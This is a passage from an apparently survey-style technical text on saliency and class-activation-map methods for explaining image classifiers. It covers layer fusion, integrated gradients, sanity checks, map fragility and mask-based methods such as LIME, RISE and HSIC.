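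The method fuses layers by taking the deepest layer at each grid size, rescaling and enlarging its map, and computing a weighted average of the maps. The settings were chosen on separate images. For brain scans, the method gives equal weight to the 30 by 30 and 8 by 8 grids. For PASCAL photographs, it gives one third of the weight to the 28 by 28 grid and two thirds to the 7 by 7 grid.

The tests used a set of 859 brain scans with outlined tumours and a set of 1,401 photographs with boxed objects, with a separate EfficientNet, a type of convolutional network, for each set. Lift is the share of the map's brightness that falls inside the target divided by the target's share of the image area, so an evenly bright map scores 1.

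| Method | Lift, scans | Pointing game, scans | Lift, photographs | Pointing game, photographs | IoU, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 2.31 | 43.31% | 1.71 | 94.72% | 26.10% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, last layer | 2.19 | 25.84% | 1.72 | 91.15% | 29.01% |
| HiResCAM | 2.02 | 25.38% | 1.63 | 91.36% | 34.81% |
| LayerCAM | 1.67 | 30.73% | 1.37 | 84.80% | 39.77% |
| Grad-CAM | 1.65 | 19.91% | 1.53 | 89.01% | 37.75% |

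Fusion helped most with small targets. Pituitary tumours covered 1.41% of the scan on average, or 0.9 cells at the last layer, and adding the finer grid raised their pointing-game score from 7.3% to 27.7%. In the photographs, the gain fell from 21.4 percentage points for objects covering less than 5% of the image to 1.0 point for those covering more than 35%. On the other localisation measures, fusion went from helping to hurting once objects reached a size of between 3.3 and 4.5 cells, close to the predicted four.

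The IoU for photographs is low partly because the objects were large. They filled 44% of the image on average, so a concentrated map covered little of the box. For objects that filled less than 10% of the image, the fused maps had a slightly higher IoU than HiResCAM's maps (33.3% against 32.6%).

Combining layers did not help by itself. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues fused the same layers using a related method with one weight per channel, the pointing-game score on scans fell from 20.49% to 18.74%. They ran every competing method on the last layer only, including LayerCAM, which was designed for several layers, and they did not test any other published fusion method, such as Poly-CAM. Their results show that a second layer improves their own method on small targets, but not that their method beats other ways of fusing layers.

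The comparison at the last layer is also unusual, because EfficientNets normally apply average pooling to their last feature maps, which should make Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree. They probably differ here because Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues took the convolution's output before its activation function, whose slope varies from place to place.

The sharper, fused maps had no clear advantage on measures of faithfulness. Over 180 scans, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.510 for the fused maps, 0.453 for the last layer alone and 0.442 for HiResCAM. The fused maps had the best insertion score, 0.847 against 0.840 for HiResCAM, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For photographs, HiResCAM had the best average on both measures. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues discount the deletion result because removing tissue creates unnatural scans. Insertion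 also creates unnatural scans, so this is a weak reason to discount only the deletion score.

### ADAPT-CAM: settings estimated from each image

Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, stay with a single layer and adapt the weighting to the image. Their method, ADAPT-CAM, begins with two numbers for each channel. E_k is the sum of its squared slopes. Q_k measures how quickly the slopes change as the activations change, and gives more weight to active cells. They combine into

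α_k ≈ ( E_k / (E_k + λQ_k) )^p

A channel whose slopes change quickly gets a lower value, because its slope predicts the effect of larger changes less reliably. ADAPT-CAM estimates λ and p from the image instead of using fixed values.

The method then subtracts from each activation the average in a window around it, divides the difference by the local variation, and takes the absolute value. It multiplies this contrast by α_k and by the positive part of the slope, then sums over the grid to get one number per channel. It then ranks the channels and reduces the weight of lower-ranked ones. On DenseNet-121, with typical settings, the first channel keeps its full weight and the 200th keeps about 3%. The map is the weighted sum of the original feature maps, lightly smoothed.

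ADAPT-CAM does computations at individual cells but gives each channel one weight for the whole grid, so, like Grad-CAM, it can highlight a place the network ignores. Its weights are never negative, so it cannot subtract evidence against the class. The contrast is also hardly local on a small grid. The window averages 6.1 cells on DenseNet-121's 7 by 7 grid, so the method compares each cell with most of the image.

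Sahar and colleagues tested it on 500 ImageNet photographs. Each figure in brackets is for the best competing method on that measure.

| Network | Average drop (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 16.8% (38.9%) | 0.582 (0.578) | 0.089 (0.092) |
| ResNet-50 | 19.1% (41.2%) | 0.530 (0.523) | 0.084 (0.088) |

Average drop fell by more than half, while the other two scores hardly changed. The insertion scores have a standard error of about 0.012, larger than either improvement. This is probably because insertion and deletion depend only on the order in which a map ranks the pixels, whereas average drop also depends on how much of the image the map leaves visible. A map with the value 1 everywhere would have no drop. ADAPT-CAM may therefore be producing broader maps rather than ranking the pixels better. Shahbodaghkhan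 and colleagues leave average drop out of their tests because of a known flaw.

To check whether the adaptive settings help, Sahar and colleagues changed one part at a time on DenseNet-121, using 250 images. The complete method had an average drop of 10.92%, against 12.57% with p fixed at 1 and 16.34% with a fixed three-cell window. But the complete method's insertion score was 0.674 in this test and 0.582 in the main test on the same network. That gap is several times the standard error, so a different random sample is unlikely to explain it. They also don't report measuring localisation on labelled objects or testing the method with randomised weights.

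### Averaging over copies, classes and methods

Augmented Grad-CAM gets finer detail from the last layer by making maps for shifted or rotated copies of the photograph. It reverses each shift or rotation on the corresponding map, then estimates one detailed map consistent with all the coarse ones instead of simply averaging them. Shifting the photograph by 16 pixels moves it half a cell on a 7 by 7 grid, so two maps together can locate an edge more precisely than either alone.

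This gain depends on the network using the same evidence in every copy of the image. If it recognises an upright dog by its face and a rotated dog by its fur, the combined map doesn't accurately show the evidence for either prediction. Eshghi and colleagues warn that high-resolution methods can amplify noise when their maps depend only weakly on the class.

Other methods merge maps from several classification tasks. *Class Activation Map Generation by Representative Class Selection and Multi-Layer Feature Fusion* (2019) pairs the target class with several others, makes a map from a two-class task for each pair, and averages the maps. *Class Activation Map generation by Multiple Level Class Grouping and Orthogonal Constraint* (2019) groups the classes at k levels and uses a separate network for each level as well as one for the original classes. Its final map for "cat" is

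M = M₀ + (1/k) Σ_{i=1..k} M_i − M₀′

where M₀ is the cat map from the original classes, M_i is the cat map from the i-th grouping, and M₀′ is the map for the remaining classes. The result can cover more of the object, since different comparisons rely on different parts. But it combines evidence from several tasks or networks, so it doesn't explain one network's decision. Averaging also hides which part distinguished the target from which rival. If a bird's wing separates it from one species and its head from another, the merged map shows both without the reason for either.

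Ensembles combine maps from different methods for the same network and class. MetaCAM takes maps from several CAM-type methods and favours the pixels that are among the brightest in many of them. This can remove an artefact that only one method produces. It helps less with an error the methods share, such as applying one weight to a whole channel. If most of the methods make that error, it can persist in the combined map even when one method avoids it.

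Sahar and colleagues object that averaging several methods reduces contrast and blurs boundaries. A more serious problem is that averaging hides disagreement between the methods. If one method gives a dog's head 1 and its collar 0, and another gives the head 0 and the collar 1, the average is 0.5 for both. The user sees an evenly bright dog, with no sign that the methods gave opposite results. In the network that could not use the bottom of the image, averaging Grad-CAM with HiResCAM would still highlight the second animal, but less brightly, whereas the two separate maps would show that something was wrong.

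## When the gradient itself misleads

Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and related methods combine the gradients of the class score in different ways, but they all start from the same gradients. If the gradient is zero at an activation that matters, no weighting rule can recover the missing evidence. Gradients can also vary so erratically that they resemble noise. Guided backpropagation avoids the noise by changing how gradients pass back through the network, but the resulting clean maps depend more on the input image than on what the network learned.

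### Saturation

Suppose a score depends on two inputs through y = min(1, x₁ + x₂), and both inputs are 1. The score is 1, and it would be 0 if both inputs were 0, so together they produce all of it. But their sum is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a small change in either input leaves the score unchanged and both gradients are zero. Averaging the gradients, keeping only the positive ones, or multiplying them by the inputs still gives zero.

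A ReLU network can easily contain this function, because for positive inputs it equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). The inputs could be two channels that detect a dog's left and right ears, where either ear is enough. Removing one input at a time doesn't change the score either, so some masking methods have the same problem. Taking the gradient of the class score before softmax avoids the flattening that softmax adds, but Lucas, Lerma and colleagues (2022) point out in *RSI-Grad-CAM* that saturation can occur at any layer.

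Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare the input with a baseline, such as a black image, that stands for the absence of any evidence. They require that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature must receive some credit. Plain gradients break this rule. Their own method, integrated gradients, satisfies it by averaging the slopes along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

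IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂x_i at x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In the example, with a baseline of (0, 0), both inputs equal t along the line and their sum is 2t. Each slope is 1 until t reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. Each input moves by 1, so each receives 0.5. The shares add up to 1, the change in the score. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

The equal split depends on the path. If x₁ rises to 1 before x₂ starts to move, x₁ receives 1 and x₂ receives 0, which also add up to the correct total. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs that play the same role and have the same values. Shapley values, which average over every order of changing the inputs one at a time, also give 0.5 each here, but they can disagree with integrated gradients. For min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and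 x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

The choice of baseline is a bigger difficulty. With a baseline of (1, 0), the score in the first example is already 1, so there is no change to divide between the inputs and both receive zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for object recognition, since the network's output for it is close to zero. But a black pixel in the photograph matches that baseline, so it always receives zero, even if it belongs to a black dog. The method also needs 20 to 300 gradient computations for each image.

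### Path averaging at intermediate layers

Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Grad-CAM*, applied this idea to feature maps. They run the network on a series of copies of the photograph that brighten from black to normal, make a Grad-CAM map for each copy and average the maps. If A^k(t) is the feature map at brightness t, and α_k^c(t) is the usual Grad-CAM weight at that brightness, the result is

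M^c = ∫₀¹ ReLU( Σ_k α_k^c(t) × [A^k(t) − A^k(0)] ) dt

apart from a constant factor. On PASCAL photographs, the gains over Grad-CAM were small. When the network received only the 15% of pixels that the map ranked highest, the average drop in confidence was 47.96% instead of 49.47% for VGG-16, and 34.49% instead of 35.80% for ResNet-50. The share of the map's brightness inside the object rose by half a percentage point or less. With 20 brightness steps, a map took 54.8 milliseconds instead of 11.3.

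One reason for the small gains may be that the formula only partly corrects for saturation. Suppose two channels are active at different places, and both activations rise steadily from 0 to 1 as the image brightens. The first adds min(1, 5a) to the score, where a is its activation, so it saturates at one fifth of full brightness. The second adds its activation. At full brightness, each contributes 1.

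| Method | Saturated channel | Unsaturated channel |
|---|---|---|
| True contribution | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Grad-CAM | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| RSI-Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 |

Integrated Grad-CAM multiplies each slope by the activation's total rise so far. The saturated channel has a slope only at the start, when its activation has hardly risen, so it ends up one fifth as bright as the other. RSI-Grad-CAM, by Lucas and colleagues, instead multiplies each slope by the small rise in activation at that step, as in a line integral. Adding up these products gives each activation's contribution along the path. The method averages these contributions over the grid to get a channel's weight, then multiplies the weight by the feature map. That last step counts strong activations twice, which makes no difference here because both activations end at 1.

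The improvement on ResNet-50 may come from averaging over darker copies of the photograph. It probably has little to do with saturation, because the score of a standard ResNet is a linear function of its last feature maps, so nothing after them can saturate.

Integrated gradients can also treat a layer's activations as the inputs. This keeps completeness for the part of the network above the layer. But Lucas and colleagues ask what set of activations could represent the absence of a feature. All zeros and the activations for a black image are both possible answers, and they can give different maps.

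Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Grad-CAM*, criticise Integrated Grad-CAM for underestimating evidence that resembles its fixed baseline. To get the channel weights, they draw many baselines from a reference set of images, pick a random point between each baseline and the photograph, and average the resulting slopes with some smoothing. A black dog differs from most of these baselines, so it can receive credit. But the map depends on the reference set, and every sampled point requires a backward pass.

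Buono and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16 using infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts the change in the output when the input changes, so lower is better. Expected Grad-CAM scored 4.99, compared with 5.73 for HiResCAM, 8.12 for Grad-CAM and 8.92 for Integrated Grad-CAM. The comparison needs some caution because one of the table's rows may contain an error. Integrated Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM have identical values on seven of the eight measures, even though they work quite differently. Expected Grad-CAM also has the highest value on a measure that the table marks as better when lower, but the text presents this result as favourable.

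### Shattered gradients

Path averaging helps when the gradient is zero at the input but not along the path to it. A different problem is that gradients can change erratically from one input to the next. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that this happens in deep ReLU networks before training.

A route from a pixel to the score adds to the pixel's slope only if every ReLU along it is active, and different images activate different units. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each image activates half the units in a layer and that a quarter of the units are active for both images. Of the routes that are open for one image, half are then also open for the other after one layer, and a quarter after two. After L layers, the share is

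1/2^L

With random weights, the routes that the images don't share contribute unrelated numbers, so the correlation between the two gradients is also 1/2^L.

To isolate the effect, Balduzzi and colleagues built untrained networks whose only input is a single number, and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced values. Neighbouring inputs had similar slopes in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the slopes looked like white noise. ResNets are much less affected because their skip connections add a block's input to its output. With the usual normalisation and rescaling, the predicted correlation between slopes at different inputs in a 100-layer ResNet is between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on the rescaling. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same contrast in convolutional networks on small photographs. They expect shattering to lessen during training, so these figures are not estimates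 for trained classifiers.

The formula still suggests why stopping at a late layer helps. In VGG-16, the gradient of the class score passes back through 15 ReLU layers to reach the pixels, which gives a correlation of about 0.00003 by the formula. It passes through only two to reach the last feature maps, which gives a correlation of 0.25.

Max pooling adds another kind of noise because it sends the whole gradient back to one position in four. Without convolutions in between, five such steps would send a cell's entire gradient to one pixel out of 1,024. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gradient's strength lies in fine spatial detail at each layer of a ResNet-50. The share jumped at each max-pooling step, in both trained and untrained networks, and was clearly lower when they used average pooling instead. In VGG-16, the gradient passes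 back through only one of the five pooling steps before it reaches the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM then averages the gradient over the grid, which reduces the remaining noise but also discards real differences between positions.

Muzellec and colleagues treat the gradient's fine detail as an artefact. They found that a gradient without it predicts the effect of a small change to the image almost as well as the full gradient. Filtering it out also improved the insertion and deletion scores of every gradient method they tried, although they chose the filter's cut-off to maximise those same scores on training images.

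Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) disagree, arguing in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that grainy gradients reflect a real reliance on fine detail, since ReLU networks sometimes base predictions on individual pixels. They trained networks that differed only in how smooth a version of the ReLU they used, and smoother versions consistently gave less grainy gradients. In their view, methods such as Grad-CAM produce smooth maps by explaining a simpler stand-in for the network, which makes the maps less faithful.

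Both accounts could be partly right. The pattern in untrained networks cannot reflect anything learned, but each slope is still correct for a tiny change to that pixel. Smoothing the gradient therefore removes information that matters to someone worried about tiny changes to an image. However, the slopes of individual pixels are a poor guide to which parts of a photograph support "dog".

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

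Much of the detail in a guided-backpropagation map comes from the photograph itself. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues partly explain this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using a network with one filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect. A filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour turns the row 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 into 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, so only the unit at the step is active. The gradient of the summed activations is −1 at the third pixel, 1 at the fourth and 0 everywhere else. It marks the edge even though the network is untrained and has no classes.

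In a deep network, ordinary backpropagation adds many positive and negative signals that partly cancel, and the result depends heavily on the weights. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signals at each step, so less cancels and the result mostly reflects which units are active. That pattern follows the edges and textures in the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and deconvolution partly recover the input even when the weights are random.

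### Tests with random weights and random labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down to the first layer, and made a new map after each step. The largest network, an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, took 17 steps. They also randomised one layer at a time while keeping the others intact.

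In the second test, they shuffled the labels on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained small networks until each had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks do no better than guessing. A map meant to reveal the relationship between images and labels should differ between a network trained on shuffled labels and one trained on the real ones.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with four measures. Two were rank correlations, one using the signed values and the other their absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and the fourth compared the directions of edges. All four measures were close to zero for a gradient map and random noise.

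Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. In one example, guided backpropagation's maps of a child's X-ray were virtually indistinguishable whether the network had been trained to estimate bone age or had random weights. For a network trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's maps did change, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

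Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the verdict suggests. On the Inception network, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of the two guided methods. Smooth, coarse maps may score high on SSIM because they have little detail that could differ, but Grad-CAM's pass still depends on the other evidence.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been given random weights, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also notes that for some methods the measures showed a clear difference between maps that looked much alike. The final multiplication by x − x′ explains most of this mismatch, because it copies the image into the map whatever the gradients are. When Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues left it out in *Investigating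 Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), the SSIM after randomisation fell by almost half and the maps looked random. They recommend looking at a map with and without the multiplier.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains networks that model the Earth's weather and climate, checks for this kind of copying. It compares the trained network's maps with the raw input as well as with maps from networks with random weights.

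### Objections to the tests

A method can also fail a sanity check largely because of the images used in the test. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing else. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may respond to it too, so similar maps don't necessarily mean that the method ignores the network. They argue that many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show one centred object.

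They therefore designed tasks for which they knew what the map should highlight. In one task, each image contained an object from one group of five classes and an object from another group of five, and only the first group determined the label. After training, a ResNet-18 classified about 77% of test images correctly. For an image of an espresso and a baboon, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso in the trained network but both objects in a random one, so guided backpropagation passed the test, as did the plain gradient.

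This shows that guided backpropagation can reflect training, at least in the examples Yona and Greenfeld present. But the network in their task had learned to ignore the baboon altogether, so the result doesn't show that the method can distinguish two classes within one network, which it failed to do for the cat and the dog.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the tests to rank methods. SSIM depends on how the values in two maps vary together, so it is close to zero for unrelated noise. A method that drew random dots would get a nearly perfect score without using the network. Plain gradients, which resemble noise, benefit from the same effect.

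Some similarity between the maps before and after randomisation is also correct. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues found that a ResNet-34's class scores remained correlated with the originals after they randomised single layers, because the skip connections carry the signal past the randomised part. A faithful map should change little when the network has changed little.

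Binder and colleagues also covered parts of photographs with blurred patches and measured how well each map predicted the effect on the class probability. Guided backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking by randomisation. But maps can do well on this test without distinguishing between classes, as in the ImageNet tests of Grad-CAM++.

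*Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the randomisation test as a necessary condition, which seems the right way to use it. A map that stays the same when the weights are randomised can't help someone debug those weights, provided the network's behaviour changed and the task leaves room for a different map. Passing the test establishes much less than failing it, since random dots pass, and so does Grad-CAM, which highlighted a second animal in a part of the image the network could not use.

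### Maps that change while the prediction stays the same

The randomisation tests change the network drastically and check whether the map changes too. A map can also change when almost nothing else does. Adebayo and colleagues cite *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani and colleagues, 2017) as evidence that people can manipulate saliency maps in unintended ways. Nearly invisible changes to a photograph can move the highlighted region without changing the predicted class. Heo and colleagues (2019) showed that altering the network instead can change its maps while hardly affecting its accuracy.

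Two functions can have nearly the same values but very different slopes. For example, x and x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of the first is always 1 and the slope of the second ranges from −9 to 11. Because a classifier's predictions depend on values and its gradient map depends on slopes, the map can change a lot when the predictions barely change. Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite research linking this fragility to sharp bends in the network's function, which smoother replacements for the ReLU reduce.

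Two networks can reach the same answer from different evidence, and faithful saliency maps should then highlight different things. But if the highlight moves only because the gradients changed, while the evidence stayed the same, the new map is misleading. The map alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

Fragility matters most when the person presenting the map has an interest in the result. A company might offer heatmaps with no highlights on faces as evidence that its hiring software ignores faces. But a developer can alter a network's maps without much loss of accuracy, so an auditor would need access to the network to make other maps and to test whether changing the faces changes the scores. Recomputing the map on slightly altered copies of the photograph is a useful check even when the map was made in good faith. If the highlight moves from a dog's head to the background while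 the score barely changes, the original map is weak evidence that the network relied on the head.

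## Masking the input and watching the score

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to an image. Masking methods test large changes by hiding part of the image, running the network again and recording how the class score changes. Most need only the network's outputs, so they also work when its internals are inaccessible. The map depends on which parts the method hides together, what it puts in their place and how it combines the scores.

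### Sliding a patch over the image

Occlusion hides one patch of the image at a time. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the prediction changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel in a late layer responded to the lettering, but the network's prediction was most sensitive to the wheel.

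*Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) gives pseudocode for turning these probabilities into a heatmap. If covering a patch changes the probability from p to p′, every pixel under the patch receives 1 − p′/p. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2 adds 0.75 to each covered pixel. The map is the sum over all patches, rescaled to add up to 1. Values can be negative where covering the image raises the probability. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that these places may contain objects of a rival class.

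Moving a 64-pixel square across a 224-pixel photograph in steps of 8 pixels takes 441 runs of the network, one for each position. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used this setting in *RISE* to compare occlusion with their own method. A smaller square gives a finer map, but it may cover too little of an object to affect the score.

Occlusion can miss evidence when the image has more of it than the network needs. Take the earlier score y = min(1, x₁ + x₂), with both inputs at 1, and add a third input, x₃, that has no effect. Hiding only one of x₁ and x₂ leaves the score at 1, so occlusion, like the gradient, gives zero to all three inputs. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) describes the same problem with a face, where covering an eye or the mouth may hardly matter but covering both may change the prediction. A larger square would help only if the two features were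 close together.

### LIME: a linear model of visible and hidden segments

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides several parts of the image at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They make many copies of the photograph, grey out a random set of superpixels in each, and run the network on all of them. They then fit a linear model to the resulting probabilities:

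g(z) = w₀ + Σ_j w_j z_j

Here z_j is 1 if segment j is visible and 0 if it is grey. (Ribeiro and colleagues write the formula without the constant w₀.) The fit minimises

Σ_z π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

where f(z) is the network's output for the altered copy and D(x, z) is its distance from the original. Copies with little hidden therefore count for more. The weight w_j is the importance of segment j, and a negative weight means that the segment counted against the class. To keep the explanation short, LIME selects a limited number of segments, ten in the original image example, before it fits the final weights.

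The default settings are 50 segments and 1,000 altered copies, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019). In 2016, explaining one prediction of the Inception network took about ten minutes.

LIME can find both causes in the three-input example. If all eight combinations of visible and hidden inputs count equally, the fitted weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, with a constant of 0.25. The fitted model correctly gives the irrelevant input zero weight, but it predicts 1.25 for the full input, where the true score is 1. The weights also depend on σ. If each hidden input multiplies a copy's influence by 0.25, the two causes' weights fall from 0.5 to 0.2. With a very small σ, only copies with at most one hidden input matter, and LIME, like occlusion, finds neither cause.

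Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people recognize a bad classifier. They deliberately trained one to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. Then they showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students had also seen the LIME explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is a large change, though some of it may come from a second look at the pictures, since the study had no group that looked twice without explanations.

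LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of its segments. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro". No set of visible and hidden segments can explain that prediction, because the sepia tone covers the whole image.

The segmentation also determines which regions the map can highlight. LIME's default algorithm, Quick-Shift, groups pixels by local similarity and ignores what the network uses. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) therefore examines whether a different algorithm would change the explanation. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that the segments are unacceptable when the image is noisy or something partly covers the object, and lets users draw their own. Drawing segments by hand can fix an obviously bad boundary, but the map then also depends on which parts the user chose to separate. *When Superpixels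 Fail on Documents* (2026) studies the choice of segmentation for document images.

### RISE: averaging random masks

RISE (randomised input sampling for explanation) needs no segments and fits no model. It multiplies the photograph I by thousands of random masks, whose values run from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible), and averages the masks in proportion to the probabilities the network returns. The importance of pixel λ is

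S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N × E[M])) Σ_i f(I ⊙ M_i) × M_i(λ)

where N is the number of masks, E[M] is the average mask value, and f(I ⊙ M_i) is the class probability for the photograph under mask i. This is roughly the average probability over the masked images in which the pixel is visible.

To make a mask, Petsiuk and colleagues set each cell of a 7 by 7 grid to 0 or 1 with equal probability. They use a coarse grid because masking every pixel independently would allow vastly more combinations, and small pixel changes can have erratic effects on a network. They then enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels and cut out a 224 by 224 window at a random position. The smooth enlargement avoids sharp edges, and the random position varies where the cell boundaries fall. They use 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

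In the three-input example, the score is 1 whenever x₁ or x₂ is visible, so RISE gives each of them a value of 1. It gives x₃ a value of 0.75 because at least one of x₁ and x₂ is visible in three quarters of the masks. Any irrelevant input would get this value, which is the average score over all masks. RISE therefore ranks the inputs correctly, but its raw values are not shares of the score. Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 removes this baseline when at least one input is irrelevant.

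Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a photograph of sheep in which ResNet-50 also detects a cow. The RISE map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep, possibly because the training photographs contained few black sheep.

The RISE paper compared RISE with other methods on ImageNet using deletion and insertion scores. It also introduced these two measures, which other researchers have since contested.

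| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE was best on all four, although its lead over LIME in deletion on VGG-16 was about as large as the variation between RISE runs. In the pointing game on PASCAL photographs, RISE scored 87.33% on VGG-16, compared with 80.00% for the best method that passes a signal backward through the network. On ResNet-50, CAM was slightly ahead of RISE, at 90.60% to 88.94%. On COCO, a harder collection of everyday scenes, RISE was narrowly first on VGG-16 and behind CAM on ResNet-50.

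Random sampling also adds noise. If a network gave every image the same probability, a correct map would be flat. But with 4,000 masks whose cells are either on or off, the number of times a given cell is visible typically varies by about 1.6%. The RISE formula divides by the expected number instead of the actual one, so this variation ends up in the map, and rescaling turns it into a full-contrast heatmap. Halving the noise takes four times as many runs. Petsiuk and colleagues show cases where RISE finds important features but cannot remove speckles from the background, and they note that objects of varying sizes make the noise worse.

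### HSIC: measuring dependence with fewer runs

Novello and colleagues reduce the number of runs by asking a different statistical question of the same kind of masked images. For each patch in a 7 by 7 grid, they measure how strongly the network's output depends on whether the patch was visible. Their measure is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which they estimate from N runs as

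tr(KHLH) / (N − 1)²

For every pair of runs, the table K records whether the patch was in the same state (visible or black) in both, and L records how similar the two outputs were. H subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the product. The result is large if runs with the patch in the same state tend to have similar outputs. If the output doesn't depend on the patch, the result is zero apart from sampling noise. In the three-input example, HSIC therefore gives x₃ zero and the two causes equal positive values.

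Unlike LIME's weights, HSIC has no sign, so evidence against the class can look as bright on the map as evidence for it. Absolute-value gradient maps have the same drawback.

Novello and colleagues compared methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows their results for ResNet-50.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.186 | 0.472 | 6.48 |
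| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.43 |
| HSIC, 764 runs | 0.106 | 0.470 | 0.96 |
| HSIC, 1,536 runs | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.124 | 0.497 | 0.13 |

HSIC is much faster than RISE and scores better on deletion, but RISE scores clearly better on insertion. Novello and colleagues suggest that sharp maps score better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. Grad-CAM++ is many times faster than HSIC and also beats it on insertion here.

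The figures for LIME need some caution because they differ between studies. On VGG-16, Petsiuk and colleagues measured a deletion score of 0.101 for LIME, while Novello and colleagues measured 0.258. RISE's score was similar in both studies, at 0.098 and 0.106 respectively. Differences in LIME's settings, such as the segmentation, may explain the gap in its scores.

HSIC can also measure the joint effect of two patches. Novello and colleagues compute how strongly the output depends on the pair, then subtract how strongly it depends on each patch alone. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the most important single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. An ordinary heatmap cannot show interactions because it has only one number for each place. They chose the examples for illustration and note that many images have no significant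 interactions.

### D-RISE: masks for object detectors

An object detector returns a list of proposals, each with a box, a probability for every class and often an objectness score, the probability that the box contains any object. There is therefore no single class score to compare across masked images. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduces D-RISE, which instead scores each masked image by how well the detector can still find the original object.

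D-RISE first generates masks as RISE does and runs the detector on each masked image. It then compares every proposal with the original detection, using

similarity = IoU of the boxes × similarity of the class probabilities × objectness

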